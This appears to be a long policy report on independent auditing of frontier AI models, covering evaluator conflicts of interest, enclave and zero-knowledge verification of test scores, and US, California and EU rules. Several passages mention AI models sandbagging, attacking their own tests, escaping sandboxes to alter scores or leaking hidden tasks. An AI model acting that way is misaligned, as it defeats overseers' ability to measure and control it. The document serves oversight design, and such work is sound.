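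METR's main protection was a statement on the first page that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement lets the company protect secrets without leaving readers to wonder whether it also cut the worst findings. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

METR also disclosed a less obvious conflict of interest, one that can arise even when a company pays its evaluator nothing. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It wrote that these considerations had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

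A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work. If investigations were routine, companies would have less reason to see them as punishment for being open, and METR would have less reason to soften its language.

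Personal and financial ties can also raise doubts about an evaluator's independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which answers the charge that Anthropic pays it but not the concern about personal ties. Brundage and colleagues recommend that people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, wait a set period before working on related matters. In such a small field, a long wait would rule out many of the people who understand the technology best.

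### Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names the first of them, an Accenture team led by Faculty, the consulting company's AI business. They are to test models and their safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

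Most outside testers see only what the developer has prepared for them. Embedded evaluators could see more, because they would be in the office during training, where they could see the tests that go badly and hear why the company decided not to publish them. For the disputed claims about Mythos Preview, they could draw a random sample of the findings that no security firm has reviewed, and use the logs behind a success rate to count the attempts that the company left out.

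An evaluator who works in the same office as the company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and may not want to embarrass people who have been helpful. METR felt some of this pressure after only six days. Regularly replacing some of the individual evaluators would help, as would having evaluators report to a manager outside the building.

Accenture also has much other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, built around Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. According to Accenture, the two companies also launched Cyber.AI, a security platform for organisations. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was bad at security work, or too dangerous to sell widely, they could damage a product their employer offers.

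On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture clearly fails the second condition. A fixed fee would satisfy the third, but Accenture might still worry about losing the next contract.

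Accenture still has some reason to be honest, because it sells advice to many companies and a reputation for hiding a client's problems would hurt it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Having both partners makes Accenture less dependent on either, but gives it a stake in the success of AI products in general. Large accounting firms face the same conflict of interest when they sell consulting to companies whose accounts they audit, and outsiders can seldom tell how much it influences a particular report.

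Anthropic has acknowledged some of these problems. The Straits Times reports that the company pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or governments. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding for some of the work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic planned to announce other evaluators within weeks. A team without commercial ties, working alongside Accenture's, could notice if Accenture left something out.

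How much outsiders learn will depend on what the evaluators publish. Anthropic said the evaluators could report incidents and give the public a more informed account of risks and benefits, but that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. A useful report would state what the evaluators asked to see, what Anthropic refused, and who could change the text before publication. Without these details, readers could not tell whether the evaluators found no problems because there were none or because they had not looked at enough.

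### Leaks, cost and false assurance

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. The public also has an interest in preventing leaks, because a stolen model could help attackers. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model without taking a copy. The developer can let them run analyses remotely on its own servers, or host them in a secure room. Auditors can also develop tests on a mock version and send them to the developer to run on the real model. International inspectors already visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential data under contracts and professional rules.

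Remote access is hard to secure because some internal signals could allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival developers try to hire them. This is a fair comparison for trade secrets, but an auditor who works for several developers at once can carry information between them, which few employees are in a position to do. Separate teams for each client would reduce this risk but require more people.

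Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Some of these figures may be too low, because the computing alone for METR's investigation cost about as much as an entire AAL-1 audit. But Anthropic's planned $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, far more than the estimate for the highest levels. A large developer can afford an audit, but a small one might struggle to, which is one reason to require less of companies with less capable models.

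The shortage of experts may be harder to solve. An auditor of security claims needs people who understand both AI models and hacking, and developers compete to hire them. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor bring in specialists from other organisations. AI can do some of the reading, as it did for METR, but people still have to catch its mistakes. If demand for audits grows faster than the number of qualified people, weak auditors will get work, and their reports may be hard to tell from good ones.

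A superficial audit could do more harm than no audit, because customers who would have been cautious about an unaudited model may trust one that has passed. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger that audits become a box-ticking exercise, and propose a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They also want auditors to treat an unjustified refusal of access as a reason for an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. The AAL scale helps only if companies accurately report the level of each audit. "Independently audited" could describe both three weeks of queries and several years of access to full records, so an announcement should state the level and what the auditors could not examine.

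### Comparing the remedies

An evaluator that depends on a developer for future work has a financial reason to please that developer. For example, if the developer pays it $1 million a year and it expects to keep the contract for five more years unless it publishes a harsh report, publishing one would cost it $5 million in expected revenue.

Rotation would limit the loss. If no evaluator could work for the same developer for more than three years, an evaluator that wrote a harsh report after the first year would lose at most $2 million, and one that wrote it after the third year would lose nothing. But evaluators take time to learn how a company works, and each change of evaluator loses some of that knowledge. AAL-3 relies on a lead auditor staying for several years. Replacing individuals within the team, or having the old and new evaluators overlap for a few months, would preserve more of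 that knowledge.

With random assignment, an outside body would draw the evaluator from a list of qualified organisations. A harsh report would not affect the evaluator's chance of getting its next assignment, and a developer could not shop around for a lenient evaluator. This is the most direct protection against the conflict of interest, but it needs a reasonably long list. If only two organisations can test a model's ability to attack hardened systems, random assignment changes little, and the developer may learn to deal with both. The body would also need separate lists for different specialisms, so that a biology team was not assigned to review exploits.

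Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes such a fund because philanthropic donations are too small and unpredictable. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could start the fund. The Forum accepts that outside assessments can add independence and expertise to a company's own work.

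A pooled fund would stop a single company from cutting off an evaluator's pay. It would do less to counter interests that developers share, such as avoiding findings that would alarm customers about AI models in general, especially if the developers' own industry body ran the fund. It would achieve little if each developer could still pick its evaluator, because a critical evaluator would not be invited and so would not be paid. The fund's managers would have to be independent of the developers, and someone other than the developers would have to choose the evaluators.

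None of these changes would remove the conflict created by an evaluator's other business with a developer. A consultancy might be willing to lose $1 million of evaluation work but not $50 million of other contracts. The researchers' letter would exclude such companies altogether, but some of them are among the organisations best able to supply large teams quickly, which may be why Anthropic turned to one. A compromise would be to let consultancies do technical work under a lead evaluator that has no other business with the developer and decides what to publish.

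A right to publish unfavourable results, which SecureBio's rules already protect, is the easiest remedy to introduce because it needs only a contract clause. However, a developer can avoid an evaluator that insists on this right, unless other evaluators also insist on it or the law requires an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards and, in some cases, regulators should receive the full report even if the public gets a shorter version. If the evaluator and developer disagree over a redaction, an independent person bound by confidentiality could read the passage and decide. The evaluator could also publish the number of passages removed and the reason for each removal, which would rarely reveal anything confidential.

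## Technical proofs that protect the model and the test

Auditors who work inside a company can examine secret material, but everyone else has to trust the auditors. Some technical methods reduce that need. Suppose a developer claims that its model solves 70% of a hidden set of 200 security tasks. The developer will not release the model's weights, because a competitor or thief could copy them. The evaluator that wrote the tasks will not release the tasks, because the answers could end up in a model's training data. The public wants to know that this model produced this score.

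Let W stand for the weights, D for the test with its scoring rules, and s for the score. The developer and the evaluator each publish a hash commitment to their secret, H(W) and H(D). The statement to prove is

score(W, D) = s

where W and D are the files behind the published digests and s is 0.7. A reader should be able to check it without seeing either file.

Usually, either the developer has had to risk handing over its model, or the evaluator has had to risk sending its questions to the developer's servers, where someone could keep them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google has protected outside testers' questions with contracts and a rule against logging them. An evaluator cannot easily check whether the company follows such a rule.

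### Running the test in isolated hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is hardware that runs a program in isolation. It encrypts the program's memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. As the enclave starts, it computes a digest of each piece of software it loads. It can then show which program ran by issuing an attestation, a report of those digests signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

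*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test a model while keeping its weights and the test secret. The evaluator first agrees the test with a regulator. An enclave then starts from published software, creates an encryption key pair and signs an attestation that includes the public key. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them. The evaluator does the same with the test.

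Inside the enclave, the software decrypts both files, computes their digests, H(W) and H(D), and runs the test in a sandbox, which outputs only a total score. The enclave signs a statement linking both digests to the score and posts it to a public log. Limiting the output to a total protects both sides. Without that limit, a dishonest evaluator could write a "test" that returned the weights as its result.

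Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. They had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight because memory was so limited.

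The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. At that speed, a model would need about 16 days to write 2.5 million tokens, the limit that Britain's AI Security Institute set for one attempt at its easier cyber tasks. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without the enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubled the cost.

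Compression also lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge questions, from 58.9% for the uncompressed model to 51.4% for the compressed one in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues' system can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the two may still score differently. This matters most when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because the compressed version may fail at tasks the original can do.

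Newer GPUs have their own isolated mode, which removes most of the delay. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers AI services in enclaves, measured a slowdown of about 7% to 11% in normal use, depending on the model. The GPU runs at nearly full speed, and most of the remaining delay comes from encrypting data that passes between it and the main processor.

Inspecting the model's internals takes longer. When Tinfoil added a plug-in for auditing, the enclave's slowdown rose to between 33% and 38%. The plug-in also forces the software into a slower mode, with or without an enclave. Together, these effects raised the time for one workload from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long. An auditor who only needs the model's answers can use an enclave with little slowdown, but one looking for sandbagging in its internal signals needs more computing time.

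### Who still has to be trusted

A reader of the signed score has to trust the company that made the hardware, because a false signature made with its key would look genuine. The hardware also has to withstand attacks. Schnabl and colleagues cite some that infer secrets from side effects of a computation, interrupt an enclave at chosen moments, or make two memory addresses refer to the same place. The developer of the tested model may control the building where the computer stands, and it has a reason to want the hidden questions.

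Attestation does not show that the software is safe, either, because it cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out. The security firm Trail of Bits audited an enclave-based AI feature in WhatsApp and concluded that enclaves are not a "silver bullet". The firm also disclosed flaws in the disk encryption that some of these systems use, which let someone with access to the disks read and change confidential data.

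Someone also has to read the test code. If the code is secret, outsiders see only its digest, and they can't tell from the digest whether the program runs the model or just prints "70%". The enclave would sign the score either way. Schnabl and colleagues rely on the regulator to prevent this, so their method protects readers better against a dishonest developer than against a developer and evaluator who cheat together.

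One proposal is to run the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, to reduce dependence on any one of them. This makes the score harder to fake, but it also gives an attacker more ways to steal the model's weights or the test. If three types of enclave each had an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that an attacker could forge all three signatures would be about 1 in 8,000, because all three would have to be broken. But one broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights or the test, and the chance of that would rise from 5% with a single enclave to about 14% with three.

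In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) notes that the leading models are too large for a single enclave, so several enclaves would have to work together over encrypted connections. She adds that outsiders need to inspect the software that runs the model, which may contain techniques the developer wants to keep secret. She considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem.

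### Pilots in 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with private data, organised an early trial with staff from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 GPU enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations. Neither side risked real secrets, because the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology data set stood in for the institute's test.

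The trial mainly tested how two organisations agree on what to run. Each side provided a made-up version of its secret file so that a researcher could write test code without seeing the real one. Both sides then reviewed, approved and signed the code. The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. Code for a realistic security test is much more complicated, so reviewing it would take much longer. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would probably want to hide.

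The first trial with real secrets took place in 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two organisations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

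This is good evidence that a company and a government institute can agree to work this way, which the 2024 trial had left open. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for a claim like Anthropic's about Claude Mythos Preview, because Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models and the test consisted of prompts and responses. Google also ran the cloud service that hosted the enclave, so the evaluators still relied partly on the company they were testing. A cloud provider with no stake in the result would be a better host.

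Isaac and colleagues give no scores in their announcement, but they suggest the method would be especially useful in cybersecurity because the tests are so sensitive. NIST, the US standards institute, has also arranged to run evaluations with OpenMined's software and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

### Proving the score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Readers can check the proof on any computer, so they do not have to trust a chip. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this for a range of small models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*.

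The developer first converts the model into a circuit, a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic steps. A setup program turns the circuit into two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The developer then runs the model on each question x and records the answer y. For each pair, the developer produces a proof that some set of weights with digest H(W) gives the answer y to the question x. Anyone with the checking key can check the proof without learning the model's weights, W.

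The developer still has to turn these proofs into a score. It can publish all of them, so that readers can count the correct answers and look for other patterns, such as whether a face-recognition model does worse on some groups of people. But competitors can use the published answers to train a copy of the model. The developer can avoid this with a further proof that checks all the others, confirms that they share the same H(W), marks the answers and reveals only the total. This proof takes more computing, and someone has to check that its marking rules are right.

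South and colleagues' method hides the weights but treats the test questions as public. The 200 security tasks could be hidden from readers but not from the developer, who needs the questions to make the proofs. If the evaluator handed over the tasks only after the developer had published H(W), the developer could not train that model on them. It could still train its next model on them, so the evaluator would need a new test each time. An enclave avoids the need for new tests, which is a large advantage when good tasks take experts months to write.

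The other obstacle is cost. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token needs its own proof. If the model generated 10,000 tokens on each of the 200 tasks, the developer would need two million proofs. The developer can produce the answers at normal speed and make the proofs afterwards, many at once, but still has to pay for the computing. South and colleagues used nanoGPT, a small program designed to reproduce GPT-2, as their example of a language model.

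In June 2026, Gloria Z still said that zero-knowledge proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. At a factor of 1,000, an hour of testing would take about six weeks. The proof also applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, whose score could differ slightly from the original's. For now, the method is better suited to a small model, or to a few important answers from a large one, than to a long security test.

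### Checking which model is in service

A proven score is of little use to customers if the company then serves them a different model, perhaps a smaller one that costs less to run. A mismatch can also have an honest reason. Security evaluators often need a version without trained refusals, and retraining a model to remove them changes the weights and therefore the digest. The company would have to explain how the two versions are related, and an enclave could certify that it had made one from the other by an agreed procedure.

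In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the hardware enclave that serves customers looks up the test result in the public log and does not start if the model's digest does not match. With each answer, it signs a statement that links the model, the customer's prompt, the response and the test score. Apple, WhatsApp and Google already use enclaves in AI products, according to Gloria Z, and the customer's device checks the attestation before it sends any data. Those companies use attestation mainly to prove that they can't read the data, but similar checks could identify the model.

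South and colleagues propose letting customers challenge individual answers, which takes less computation than proving every answer. A customer picks an earlier answer, and the company must prove that the model with digest H(W) could have produced it. Suppose the company secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests, and that model's answers never pass a challenge. A customer who challenges 30 answers at random has about a 96% chance of detecting the substitution. If the company uses the cheaper model for only 1% of requests, the chance falls to 26%.

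Customers can also compare outputs without the company's help. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. One way to judge the difference is to mix the answers, split them at random into two groups and measure again. If random splits rarely differ as much as the real sets do, the two sources probably differ.

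*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both answered mathematics and science questions detectably differently from the official versions. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the result covers only the prompts tested. A dishonest service could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

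A failed test does not prove fraud, since a changed setting or an added instruction can also alter the answers. Testers who check an honest service 20 times at the usual 5% threshold also have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the checks are independent. For a closed model, the reference answers usually come from the developer's own official service, so the comparison can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that has changed its own model, unless an evaluator saved answers from the version it tested.

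### What each method says about the 70%

If the model solved 140 of the 200 hidden tasks, the methods would confirm different parts of the developer's claim.

| Method | What it would confirm | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The model behind H(W) solved 140 of the 200 tasks behind H(D) | The hardware, its maker and whoever reviewed the test code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, for a version of the model with rounded numbers | The cryptography, the conversion of the model and the marking rules |
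| Comparison of outputs | The public service resembled a reference copy on the prompts tried | That the reference copy is the model that took the test |
| Signed answers from the serving hardware | A particular answer came from the model behind H(W) | The serving hardware, its maker and its software |

None of these proofs shows whether the tasks are good. Suppose 60 of the 200 tasks use old flaws whose solutions were in the training data, and the model solved all 60 from memory. It then solved 80 of the other 140, or 57%, which is a better estimate of its skill on new flaws. The enclave would sign the same 70% score whether or not the model had memorized those solutions, and it would also sign a score on 200 copies of one easy task.

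Certificates for the test itself could help a little. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) presents a system in which enclaves certify properties of confidential data sets, models and software. Such a certificate might state how many tasks are duplicates or how many use flaws that became public after a certain date. A security expert would still have to read a task to judge whether it measures a useful skill.

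Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing programme, thinks tests should be public. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares them to the encryption methods that protect government systems, which people trust because anyone can examine them. But knowing how an encryption method works does not give someone the secret key, whereas a model that has seen a test's answers may pass without the skill being tested. Publishing the method and some sample tasks, while hiding the rest, would let outsiders judge the test's quality and keep most of its value.

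The proofs also apply only to the set-up the testers used, so a developer that wanted to stay below a safety threshold could obtain a valid proof of a score reached with weak tools. Double-blind testing can make weak elicitation harder to notice, because the developer cannot see its model's attempts. OpenAI found the memory problem in the ARC-AGI-3 harness by studying its model's attempts.

Finally, a signed score doesn't show whether there were other runs or how they scored. Suppose the model has a 65% chance of solving each task. In a single run of 200 tasks, it has about an 8% chance of solving at least 140, or 70%. If the testers run the whole test 20 times, there is about an 80% chance that at least one run reaches 70%, and they could publish only that run.

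The evaluator can limit this, because the enclave cannot run the hidden test without the evaluator. The two sides could also have the enclave record the start of every run in the public log, so that a run without a published score would be obvious. The log would not reveal what the developer did on its own computers with other tests or other models. Finding those runs would require the company-wide monitoring of the highest assurance level. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators report the context of each result, including the scope of the test, the methods and the resources they had. Readers need that information just as much when a score is signed.

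### Tests with tools and a network

The statement score(W, D) = s works best for a test in which the model reads a question and writes an answer. In a realistic security test, the model runs programs, attacks other machines and reacts to what they send back. The score then also depends on the environment, E, and on everything that arrives over the network, N. The evaluator would need to prove

score(W, D, E, N) = s

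and commit in advance to as much of E and N as it can.

An enclave protects only what is inside it. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a software agent in an Amazon enclave, where it sends prompts to Claude over the internet. The enclave works as designed, but Anthropic still receives the prompts. In a test, an agent with the same connection could get help from a stronger model or a person, and the attestation would still cover only the weights in the enclave. The agent could also send the hidden tasks out.

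The obvious remedy is to cut off the internet and put copies of the tools and target machines inside enclaves. For a range like the AI Security Institute's "The Last Ones", that means about 20 machines as well as the model. If some of them ran on ordinary computers, whoever controlled those computers could weaken a defence during the test. The evaluator would also need a signed record of the messages between machines. A zero-knowledge proof also can show that the model gave a certain response to a tool's output, but not that the output was genuine.

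A model that is good at security might attack the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. A stronger model might break out of the sandbox and change its own score. The attestation records which software the enclave started with, so it might not reveal that the model later tampered with that software. Scoring in a second enclave, which receives only the model's final submission, would make it harder for the model to change its score.

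For some tasks, the evaluator can avoid part of the problem by checking only the finished exploit. Taylor points out that anyone can download an AI system's machine-checkable mathematical proofs and verify them in minutes. Similarly, an enclave can run an exploit against a fresh copy of the target without repeating the model's long search. A successful run shows that the exploit works on that target, but the evaluator still needs the full record to show that the model wrote it without help.

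## Laws and agreements that call for outside checks

A developer can decline almost every check described so far. Officials and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have adopted several laws and agreements that mention outside checks of advanced AI models, but few require a developer to accept one.

If a law requires an audit, the company has to let an outsider examine its model or records, but if the law only requires the company to report how far outsiders were involved, it can comply by reporting that none were. The table compares five laws and agreements as they stood in December 2026.

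| Instrument | Who is covered | What outsiders check | Who checks | Who sees the result | Refusal or false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Developers that volunteer | The model's cyber capabilities | Federal agencies | The government, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No penalty in the order |
| White House accord (US) | The six companies that signed | Whether the company's controls work | An auditor working with the company | A committee of the company's board | No penalty in the accord |
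| SB 53 (California) | Developers of very large models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Nothing, unless the company's own framework promises it | Whoever the company chooses | The public, in summary | Up to $1 million per violation |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Compliance and serious risks | The European Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
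| Code of Practice, safety chapter (EU) | Companies that sign | Serious risks, including cyberattacks | Evaluators the company appoints | The Commission's AI Office | No separate fine, but the AI Act still applies |

### The classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The lead agencies were the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director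 decides whether a model meets it, after consulting other officials.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. In a release like Project Glasswing, the government would get the model before Apple or Microsoft. Thirty days is about 21 working days, compared with the four that SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could take part and offer much less. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

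A developer can also refuse to take part, or release a model despite a worrying assessment, because the order states that its section on AI models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The order has no penalty for misleading the agencies, although knowingly making a false statement to federal officials can be a crime under other laws.

A White House official said that the framework was complete by its August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). If a developer now announces that its model has been through the process, readers will not know what the model had to do or how long officials had to test it.

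The order creates what Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* calls a "classified yardstick". It gives no reason for the classification, but there are good ones. A realistic test might use unpatched flaws or draw on what the NSA knows about real attackers. Published tasks could end up in a model's training data, and a published threshold would show a developer how to stay just below it. IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the order partly because the government has "access to classified systems the private sector does not possess".

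These reasons justify hiding the tasks and perhaps the threshold. They are much weaker reasons to hide how many models the agencies have assessed, which companies took part or how long each assessment lasted. The order does not require the agencies to publish any of this or report it to Congress. In June, White House officials told the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments. The same month, Senator Ted Budd asked in his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that the centre be free to publish its research as far as possible, because this would help companies that develop models and benchmarks.

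### One body that sets and applies the standard

Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch errors. The director must consult officials from other agencies, but they work for the same administration, and the order does not require the director to follow their advice.

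Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already do AI and security work for the agencies involved and have the secure buildings that classified testing requires. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order contains none.

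This would be an improvement, mainly because a second technical team could notice a bad test. The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. They depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might find it hard to contradict the director on a politically sensitive model. Their findings would presumably stay classified too, so the public would know that someone had checked the assessment but not what they had found.

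Another part of the order may be more useful for checking claims like Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary collaboration from industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws, validate them and prioritise patches. The clearinghouse could publish how many of each company's findings it had confirmed without describing any of them, but the order does not require this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

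### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

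The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text of the accord. Each company that signed promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. Each also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who would assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports.

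That task does not include checking what the company tells the public. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic's monitoring works and never examine the vulnerabilities the company says its models found. The audit could still be relevant to capability claims, because the controls include monitoring of cyber capabilities, and a thorough auditor would ask whether the company's hacking tests can detect a dangerous ability.

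The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, companies could give their auditors very different levels of access and all report that they had complied. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not commit the companies to publish anything.

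At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January. An auditor hired on time may therefore start work a month before the company has to set the standards for the controls under review. A new federal Super Intelligence Force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

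### California's duty to report

California's SB 53 is binding, but it requires disclosure rather than an audit. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text that the governor signed in September 2025. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes their approach to using third parties. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that involved none can comply by reporting that.

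An earlier draft of the law would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of their compliance with their own safety protocols, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The requirement would have begun in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not include it.

A company that promises outside testing can still become legally required to do it. A large developer has to follow its own framework, so if the framework promises that outsiders will test every major model, skipping a test would violate the law. The developer can change the framework, but it has to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. One drawback is that this gives a cautious company a legal reason to promise less.

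SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The definition of catastrophic risk limits which security claims the ban covers. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. The ban would therefore cover a false statement that a model cannot carry out such an attack alone, but probably not a false count of the flaws a model had found or a false statement about how well it helps a human hacker write exploits.

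The duty to report accidents is similarly narrow. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm to qualify, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An OpenAI agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have met this definition unless it involved such deception. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public receives only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

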